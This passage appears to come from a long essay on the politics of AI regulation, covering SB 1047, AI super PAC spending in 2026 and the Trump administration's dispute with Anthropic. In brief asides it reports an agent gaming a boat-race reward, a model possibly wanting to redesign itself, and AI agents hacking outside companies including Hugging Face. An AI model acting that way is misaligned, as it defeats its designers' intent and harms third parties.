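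But a developer can apply a rule based on cost before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Such a rule also spares startups, whereas extending the law to dangerous small models would have covered many of the companies that Y Combinator said it was protecting. Legislators had to choose between missing some dangerous models and regulating many harmless ones, and in SB 1047 they leaned strongly towards the first.

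### Allies who agreed on little else

Kohler (2024) writes in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that SB 1047 set off an argument about innovation, safety and whether individual states should regulate AI. People who were usually on the same side disagreed.

| | For the bill | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Anthropic, with reservations | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Donald Trump's backers in technology | Elon Musk | Marc Andreessen |
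| Democrats | Scott Wiener and most Democratic state legislators | Nancy Pelosi and eight other members of Congress from California |
| Scientists | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng |

Anthropic asked for changes in July and got many of them. In August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though the company was not certain. OpenAI said Congress should make such rules. More than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI then publicly supported the bill, some against their employer's position. Musk wrote that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, although his company, xAI, was training large models.

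Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, complained that it focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had made the same complaint about the pause letter, but Lofgren used it against regulation that the technology companies also opposed. Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*, replied that it was surprising to see members of a gridlocked Congress obstruct a state that was trying to act.

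More than 120 people in Hollywood, including Jane Fonda, Mark Ruffalo and J.J. Abrams, signed a letter supporting the bill. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also supported it. The union had gone on strike the year before, partly over the use of AI to copy performers, so its members had a grievance against AI companies regardless of what they believed about superintelligence.

The Assembly passed the final version of SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists at least two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, among the Assembly members who voted yes. Knowing only that someone voted Democratic or supported Trump was not enough to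 guess their view of the bill. Knowing whether they admired Andreessen or had signed the statement on extinction would have helped much more, although Musk, who had signed the pause letter, was friendly with both camps.

### Two polls

Both sides told Newsom that the public agreed with them. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, asked Californians about a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models "cause catastrophic harm and they did not take appropriate precautions". It found 59% in favour and 20% against.

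The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, asked about a law under which "small startup companies" might pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not following "orders from state bureaucrats". It added that some people expected companies to leave the state and take jobs with them. This time, 28% supported the law and 46% opposed it.

The chamber's wording was much less accurate, since the cost threshold excluded small startups. The institute described the bill's main duties fairly but gave no reason to oppose them, and few people are against "appropriate precautions". Support was 31 points lower with the chamber's wording, which suggests that most respondents had no firm opinion of the bill and were reacting to the description they had just read. Newsom could not learn from either poll how Californians would feel after hearing the best arguments from both sides.

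### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message he wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules to depend on how people used a system, including whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

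Newsom's reasons had little in common with the campaign's warnings about jailed founders. He agreed that California needed safety rules with enforceable consequences and should not wait for a catastrophe. Taken literally, his main objection was an argument for a law that covered more companies. He preferred to regulate how AI is used, which works well for software that screens job applicants but less well for a model that can help someone make a pathogen. In that case the danger comes from the model's capabilities, and the person misusing it will not register the use with the state.

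Newsom's veto message cannot show how much the lobbying influenced him. He had praised the state's AI industry all year and was widely expected to run for president, and Pelosi's opposition to the bill made a veto easier to defend within his party. But he did not oppose all AI regulation. The legislature sent him 38 AI bills that session, according to Pillsbury, and he signed many of them.

*A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) advised supporters to learn from the defeat and tailor their next attempt. Wiener did so with SB 53, a narrower transparency law that Newsom signed a year later. New York passed its own frontier-model law, the RAISE Act, and one of its sponsors became the technology investors' first big target.

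### Making an example of Alex Bores

Leading the Future, a super PAC, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, traced $125 million in donations to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones.

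Alex Bores, a former computer engineer in the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future declared him its main target more than a year before the general election. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article, relays a LessWrong analysis that the aim was to "make an example" of him, whether or not he lost. The same analysis cited unnamed policy contacts who said that advisers were warning members of Congress against taking the safety camp's positions. This evidence is second-hand and comes from people who had taken a side, but Fairshake had openly used the same strategy.

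The advertisements against Bores focused on immigration, accusing him of "enabling ICE and powering their deportations" because he had worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts from Immigration and Customs Enforcement. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Bores said he had left over that work. Joe Lonsdale, who had promoted e/acc on his podcast, was one of Leading the Future's donors. He had co-founded Palantir and made money from it, and he was helping to pay for an attack on Bores for having worked there.

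Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards on AI and gets much of its money from Anthropic, defended Bores. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, promised Bores's side another $3.5 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives final totals of more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks together, about two-fifths of their spending on primaries that year.

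Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, in a race that Mayor Zohran Mamdani stayed out of (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not replace a supporter of regulation with an opponent. Its rivals outspent it by nearly two to one and still lost. The result is weak evidence that either network's money changed the outcome, though a state legislator considering an AI bill might mainly notice that Bores's bill brought $8 million of attacks.

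Anthropic's part was indirect. According to Koltai, it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. Sledge reported that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. Public First Action still passed about $24 million to three super PACs. Outsiders cannot tell whose money that was, and a restricted gift can free other donations for campaigning. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the network.

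### Advertisements without AI

Voters first saw the two networks' advertisements in the March primaries in Texas and North Carolina. According to a copy of an NBC News report, the early ones dealt with subjects such as ICE, Trump and health care and did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that at least seven congressional candidates in the state had received a total of more than $2.8 million from AI-linked super PACs, some of it for advertisements that never mentioned the technology. In Oregon, ArcaMax reported, AI money funded messages telling voters that the Democrat Val Hoyle was "standing up to big pharma".

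Both networks have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future's Republican arm called Chris Gober, a candidate in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Its Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA". Public First's super PACs likewise supported or criticised Trump depending on the audience. Koltai, who examined more than 300 online video campaigns, wrote that the advertisements often did not mention AI. The donors' disagreements about AI cut across party lines, but they used partisan divisions to win votes.

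Some messages did concern AI. WIRED (2026) reported that Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, offered influencers sample lines about the danger of China taking Americans' data and jobs, ending with "I'm Team USA!!!" In Kansas, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit".

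None of the advertisements these reporters quoted mentions human extinction or loss of control over AI. *The AI Election* (2026), a review by the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, found that some Democratic candidates warned of AI's dangers, a category broad enough to include scams and lost jobs. The most common themes in the 136 races it identified were the cost of living, data centres and corruption. Existential risk was therefore a minor theme at most. The donors may care about it a great deal, but they had little reason to test an unfamiliar argument on voters when they could run advertisements about immigration and drug prices.

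### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, according to Stan. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that more than $20 million of AI money, mostly from Meta and Google, had also gone to state races by August. That spending followed three years in which the states had done most of the regulating of AI.

After the Bores race, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign-finance watchdog, told him the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres and AI systems that their makers say will take jobs and "maybe kill us all".

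On 3 November, Democrats won control of Congress. White (2026) examined the competitive races one by one in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. The $250 million includes spending by cryptocurrency companies, which spent much more than AI companies, but White also reported the AI groups' spending separately.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
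| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Collins lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI rules | Buckhout lost in November |
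| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary, from Public First | Ricketts won |

The South Carolina money, which Stan put at $4.8 million, came from Leading the Future's network. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". The Tech Oversight Project found an advertisement that attacked Buckhout for receiving support from an AI super PAC.

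Republicans did badly across the country, and most of the losing candidates in the table were Republicans who might have lost anyway. Public First's success in Colorado may owe as much to the national mood as its failure in Alabama does. Ballot measures on data centres are clearer evidence of what voters thought, because people voted on the issue directly. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures that day, according to Stan. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also reported that opposition to data centres helped shape important races. But a person can vote against a data centre because of electricity bills or noise without having any view on whether AI will escape human control.

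The results also only partly support the idea that money had frightened politicians into silence. In September, *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) described both parties as unwilling to take on the AI industry despite voters' distrust of it. By November, Democrats in more than 130 races had run advertisements against technology companies, but they mostly avoided discussing how the law should treat the most powerful models, the issue that had made Bores a target.

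In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank.

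## The Trump administration, Anthropic and the split on the right, 2025–2026

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, hours after returning to office. Party affiliation had been a poor guide to which side people took in the fight over SB 1047 the previous autumn, but Trump's officials cast the dispute as partisan. By March 2026 they had called Anthropic "woke", blamed its conduct on effective altruism and tried to stop every military contractor from doing business with it. But some of Trump's best-known supporters wanted much stricter limits on AI than Anthropic did.

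### How safety became "woke"

Biden's order had made it easy to confuse several worries about AI. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests and federal agencies to guard against discrimination by software used in housing, hiring and public benefits. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed his own, calling for AI free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

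In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He also attacked European rules on online content, promised that American AI would not become a tool of censorship, and suggested that big companies asking for safety rules might want protection from competitors. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute and complained of censorship "under the guise of national security". Ted Cruz had similarly linked AI safety to censorship in his 2024 letter to RAND.

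Trump's order against "woke AI" followed in July. It restricted federal agencies to language models that were accurate and politically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as the main threat to neutrality. The standard example of "woke AI" was Google's image generator, which in early 2024 had drawn Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. Google had tuned it to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where that made no sense.

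This blunder is connected to AI safety because companies use similar training methods to stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb and to influence how it discusses race. A conservative who distrusts Google's engineers has reason to ask who chooses a model's values. But whether a company has given its model a political slant is a different question from whether anyone can control a model much more capable than its makers. Someone worried about hidden slants should also want better ways to find out what training has done to a model, and many alignment researchers are trying to develop them.

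The administration's policy was less hostile to this research than its speeches were. Its AI Action Plan, also published in July, directed officials to remove DEI and misinformation from the government's guidance on AI risk, but supported research on how models work and how to control them. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, thought the plan delivered on some safety topics. In *The Devil You Know*, he told safety advocates it mattered that the White House had produced this plan rather than Andreessen's manifesto.

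### The creature in the dark

Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded Anthropic, gave a speech at a conference in Berkeley and published it on 13 October 2025 as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He recalled being afraid of shapes in his childhood bedroom, which turned out to be a pile of clothes or a lampshade when he switched on the light. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

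Clark gave several reasons for his fear. Anthropic's newest model sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool. He called this a symptom of something complex that its makers could not fully explain, and said his argument did not depend on whether the model was conscious. He also described a 2016 OpenAI experiment in which an AI system playing a boat-racing game learned to circle through the same high-score barrel, crashing and catching fire, without ever finishing the race. The system pursued the score its designers rewarded instead of the victory they wanted, and Clark thought language models had the same problem. AI was also starting to write parts of the software used to build its successors, and Clark said he could not rule out that a model would want to redesign itself.

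His proposals were mild compared with his metaphors. He wanted AI companies to listen to labour groups and religious leaders, and he urged the public to force the companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He also questioned his opponents' motives, saying some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince everyone that AI was just a tool.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses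 Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser and a former partner at Andreessen's firm, then made the quarrel explicitly partisan. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Krishnan argued effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally been allies of the left and were angry about losing influence. He also told them to talk to people who use and sell AI "in the real world", according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. Clark had asked for something similar in the speech that started the argument.

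Krishnan had some evidence for his claim. Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried had been large donors to Democrats, Anthropic had hired officials from Biden's White House, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had compared Trump to a "feudal warlord". But a Democratic governor had dealt the safety lobby its worst defeat, and some of its earliest critics were on the left. Brendan Steinhauser, one of the advocates who answered Sacks that week, was a Republican strategist who had helped organise the Tea Party.

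The technology investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys". His support was weak evidence that AI safety was nonpartisan, since he was among the Democrats' biggest donors and his firm had invested in Anthropic. Sacks replied that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, a charge unrelated to AI. Elon Musk endorsed Sacks's reply in one word, although he had signed the 2023 pause letter and supported SB 1047.

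On 21 October Amodei published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He agreed with Vance that policy should maximise AI's benefits and minimise its harms, praised the AI Action Plan and pointed to Anthropic's $200 million agreement with the Pentagon. He also cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found an earlier Anthropic model less politically biased than most rivals. He did not mention creatures, extinction or loss of control. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* treated it as absurd that the head of an American AI company had to give such assurances.

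### Would the rules have helped Anthropic?

Regulatory capture is a claim about who gains from a rule, so it can be tested against what Anthropic asked for.

| What Anthropic supported | Who would bear the cost | How Anthropic might gain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California's transparency law | Mainly AI developers with revenue above $500 million, including Anthropic | It already published safety policies, so it had less to change than some rivals |
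| A similar national standard | The largest developers | One set of rules in place of many |
| Letting states pass AI laws until Congress acted | Any company those laws covered | Little, since it would have to obey them too |
| Limits on selling advanced chips to China | Nvidia and Chinese AI companies | Weaker Chinese competitors |

SB 53 does not fit well with Sacks's charge that Anthropic wanted regulation to keep out newcomers, because most of the law's duties fall on large developers. The law deals with catastrophic risk, which includes serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion of damage, and it covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. Large developers must publish how they manage such risks and report serious incidents. A smaller company that trains a very large model has a few duties, but a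 startup that builds its product on someone else's model has none. Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $7 billion a year, and Amodei wrote that it had proposed an early version of the exemption for smaller companies.

Sacks was wrong to call Anthropic "principally responsible" for state regulation. Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it only three weeks before Newsom signed it. Many other state bills concerned deepfakes, discrimination or children. Sacks had a better argument about the number of laws, because a startup could struggle to follow fifty sets of rules even if each one was reasonable. Anthropic also preferred a national standard but did not want state laws blocked before one existed.

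The suspicion is stronger where the rules would restrict Anthropic's competitors. Limits on chip exports would hurt Chinese companies that sell cheaper models or give them away. In July 2026, 25 companies signed a letter supporting models with downloadable weights, but Anthropic did not. Critics accused it of quietly lobbying for restrictions that would hurt Chinese rivals. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* reported Amodei's reply that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". His national security argument for chip limits would apply even if Anthropic had no Chinese competitors, and the company had given up sales to Chinese-controlled firms. Anthropic may sincerely support the limits, but it could still profit from them.

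In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He thought they disagreed with Sacks about where the technology was going. Sacks saw systems improving gradually and still needing human supervision, while Clark expected AI to start improving itself. Koçak and colleagues found that most arguments over existential risk come from disputes about forecasts like this one. Progress since Albergotti's article has been closer to Clark's forecast.

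Sacks accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of AI, but the company also had critics who were more worried than it was. In a debate quoted in Albergotti's article, Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, said that Anthropic's staff were genuinely concerned but that its mission was hypocritical. He argued that the company made the danger look manageable, because if the people who warn about AI are building it, everyone else will think it is fine to build it too.

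### "Defective altruism"

In early December 2025, Amodei met administration officials and senators from both parties to repair relations, as Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*. The same week, Anthropic and the Pentagon began exchanging emails about a contract, and the negotiations ended in a much worse dispute.

Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the company had a Top Secret facility clearance. Its terms for military work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person's decision. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it, according to the fullest account of the dispute, the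 US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace the restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons alone, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not foreseen. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, used the language of the "woke AI" campaign. Lawfare reported that in January he promised to remove "equitable AI" and other "social justice infusions" from the armed forces, and said the military would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Fortune (2026) later described Anthropic's limits as "seemingly woke demands", though neither limit had anything to do with diversity.

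Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might treat Claude as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force Anthropic to supply it without the limits.

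Amodei replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and wrote that the terms of its "defective altruism" would never outweigh the lives of American troops. He also barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

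Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) described the two prohibitions as narrow exceptions and did not mention effective altruism. The company did have links to the movement through early investors and the family ties that OpenAI's lawyer had raised with Ilya Sutskever. But people can object to mass surveillance without being effective altruists, and civil libertarians have done so for decades. In *AI vs. the pentagon*, the newsletter writer jasmi called Hegseth's post "long and dumb" but admitted that its joke, "defective altruism", was "pretty good".

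The Pentagon also had a serious case. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the military phone them for approval if it needed an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to do this in the middle of an operation. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations" once it is part of military systems. Anthropic's own rhetoric supports this argument. In an interview with Clark, Thompson reminded him that Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and asked why private companies should be allowed to build such a technology for profit. The comparison makes it hard for Anthropic to explain why its terms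 of service should bind an elected government.

But the Pentagon could have settled the matter by buying from another company, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The court case was about the punishment of Anthropic.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its opinions, and had denied it a fair process. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. The government's four-page written justification listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons.

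Judge Lin cited several signs that officials did not really fear sabotage. The day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". In April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, for cybersecurity. Lin called the measures against Anthropic "illegal and baseless", according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported that she permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures.

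The federal appeals court in Washington heard the case under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it had refused to suspend that designation during what it called "an active military conflict". Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court probably would. For now Anthropic remains under this narrower designation, despite its win against the wider ban.

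The judges did not divide neatly by party. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* noted that Biden had appointed Lin and Trump had appointed both members of the Washington majority. But a Republican president had also appointed the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson. Those who filed briefs for Anthropic were even more mixed. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, retired military officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and a group of Catholic theologians. It also lists the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank whose Jon Askonas had criticised SB 1047, and Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan. AFPI says it filed the only brief for the government.

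Little of this concerned existential risk. In the emails Lin described, Amodei based his argument on Claude's unreliability and on civil liberties, not on the danger that AI might escape human control. The two issues are indirectly linked, because a system that did escape would be more dangerous if it already ran weapons, and because the government put on the record an essay in which Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". The essay is evidently *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes humanity as entering a dangerous rite of passage. But a person could support both of Anthropic's prohibitions while thinking extinction by AI is a fantasy, or take extinction seriously and still think elected officials should decide how to use weapons.

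The government's lawyers came closer than Anthropic's to the central worry about runaway AI. They told Lin that AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not inspect them as it would hardware. Michael's memo warned of a "black box" with hidden biases, whose behaviour might drift. Alignment researchers had made the same point for years. The administration applied this argument only to Anthropic, and Lin noted that it had conceded Claude was inherently no riskier than any other such model.

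### Republicans who fear AI

While Trump's advisers were describing fear of AI as left-wing, Republicans were helping to defeat the technology industry's main request to Congress, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of Trump's budget bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene admitted that she had voted for the bill without knowing about the provision and said she would have opposed it. Steve Bannon campaigned against the moratorium on his podcast, and 17 Republican governors objected to it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to remove it.

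Senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz had championed the moratorium, but even he voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed. Her main concerns were children and the musicians whose voices AI can copy, while others defended states' rights. The vote is good evidence that Republicans were willing to defy the technology industry, but not that they feared runaway AI. The dispute continued in December, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The New Republic describes congressional Republicans as still determined to override those laws.

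Some people on the populist right feared runaway AI. Bannon has employed a "transhumanism editor", Joe Allen, for years, and regards the industry's hope of merging people with machines as an attack on human nature. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told a conservative conference in September 2025 that this hope was incompatible with American ideals. That month he and Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who had wanted to license AI developers, introduced a bill that would require companies to submit their most advanced systems for federal testing, including tests for loss of control. Greene was more concerned with loyalty. According to Zvi, in *AI #138 Part 2*, she said Trump was helping donors from AI and cryptocurrency at the expense of his base.

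To religious conservatives, a plan to build something superior to people can look like idolatry as well as recklessness, because many Christians believe that God made human beings in his image. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two evangelical pastors who had advised Trump, urged him to pursue AI that cures disease but not uncontrollable machines smarter than people. The same month, Pope Leo XIV made AI one of the first subjects of his papacy. Vance, a Catholic, said soon afterwards that he hoped the pope would offer moral leadership on AI, which American politicians were badly placed to give.

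These groups appeared together on 22 October 2025, the day after Amodei's reply to Sacks, when the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement called for a ban on developing AI that can outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as they had in 2023. This time so did Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI. Amodei did not sign the statement, which would have banned what Anthropic was trying to build. This is hard to reconcile with Krishnan's picture of a single safety lobby.

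The list of names shows that worry about superintelligence had crossed party lines among prominent people. It is weaker evidence that they could act together, because the text didn't specify who would enforce the ban or how. Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of a ban would require governments to track advanced chips worldwide. Bannon, who has long attacked international institutions, would be unlikely to support that.

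### Peter Thiel and the Antichrist

The investor Peter Thiel made enforcement the centre of a very different religious argument. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, rules the world before its end. Recordings reached The Washington Post and The Guardian. The Tech Oversight Project's *Big Tech Buying Influence, Threatening Nonprofits, and … Summoning the Antichrist?* called the subject a "bizarre obsession", but his reasoning can be followed without sharing his theology:

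1. People have good reason to fear catastrophes from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI.
2. Only a government with power over every country could be sure of preventing them.
3. Such a government would be a tyranny that nobody could escape.
4. The Antichrist will therefore come to power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from the New Testament.

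Thiel said that in the twenty-first century the Antichrist would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Yudkowsky or the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. Thiel had once been a major donor to Yudkowsky's institute.

The third step is a version of the accelerationists' worry about concentrated power, which many safety advocates share. But the second step is too strong. Countries have limited nuclear weapons for decades, though imperfectly, through treaties, inspections and threats, without a world government. Under the last step, a warning becomes more suspicious as it convinces more people, whether or not it is true. A listener who accepted that step could dismiss Yudkowsky without considering whether engineers can control what they build.

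Thiel had a financial stake in the debate as an investor in AI and the chairman of Palantir, through which the military had used Claude. His theology had no obvious following among the religious leaders worried about AI. Benanti signed the superintelligence statement two weeks after the last of Thiel's lectures.

### A safe enemy

Safety advocates were a strange choice of opponent for Sacks and the rest of the tech right because, as Leicht pointed out, they were perhaps the most pro-technology and least left-wing of its adversaries. People who wanted to protect jobs or keep chatbots away from children were much more hostile to the industry. He attributed the antagonism partly to old quarrels within Silicon Valley and partly to the safety movement's mistakes and hasty political alliances.

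He thought people had underrated another reason: "there are no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators". Sacks could mock effective altruists without offending any powerful Republican, but dismissing fears about jobs and children's mental health in the same way would have started a fight with Hawley and others whom Trump needed. According to Leicht, the technology investors had brought Trump expertise, business ties and money but few voters, so they did best on subjects that most voters ignored. As AI became more prominent, they would have to confront other parts of Trump's coalition.

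This explains why Sacks talked so much about effective altruism and so little about Bannon, who was campaigning for an outright ban on superintelligence. But the explanation is inferred from the pattern of attacks, and Sacks may simply have believed what he said. Anthropic was the only leading AI company to support SB 53, which gave him a plausible reason to single it out. The explanation also fits Hegseth less well, since he was not part of the tech right and had a contract to settle. He may have mentioned effective altruism because Sacks and others had already taught his audience to despise it.

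Leicht advised both sides to make a deal on national rules. He warned safety advocates that if the technology investors lost their influence, populists with a weaker grasp of AI would probably replace them. He told the investors that the money they spent fighting safety advocates would not protect them from their own party. A month later, Sacks denounced the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

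## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism, autumn 2026

Before September 2026, the officials who attacked effective altruism were each pursuing their own dispute. David Sacks wanted fewer AI laws, and Pete Hegseth, who mocked Anthropic's "defective altruism", wanted to use its models without limits. In September, Donald Trump joined them. He called fear of AI a hoax, his Defense Department named effective altruism as the enemy, and one of his political advisers wrote a memo on why Americans should despise it. Yet by the end of the month he had signed an accord with AI companies whose leaders had warned about AI.

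### One week in September

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and warned that the company was developing AI too quickly. His warnings "exploded across Washington", according to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026). They followed several incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

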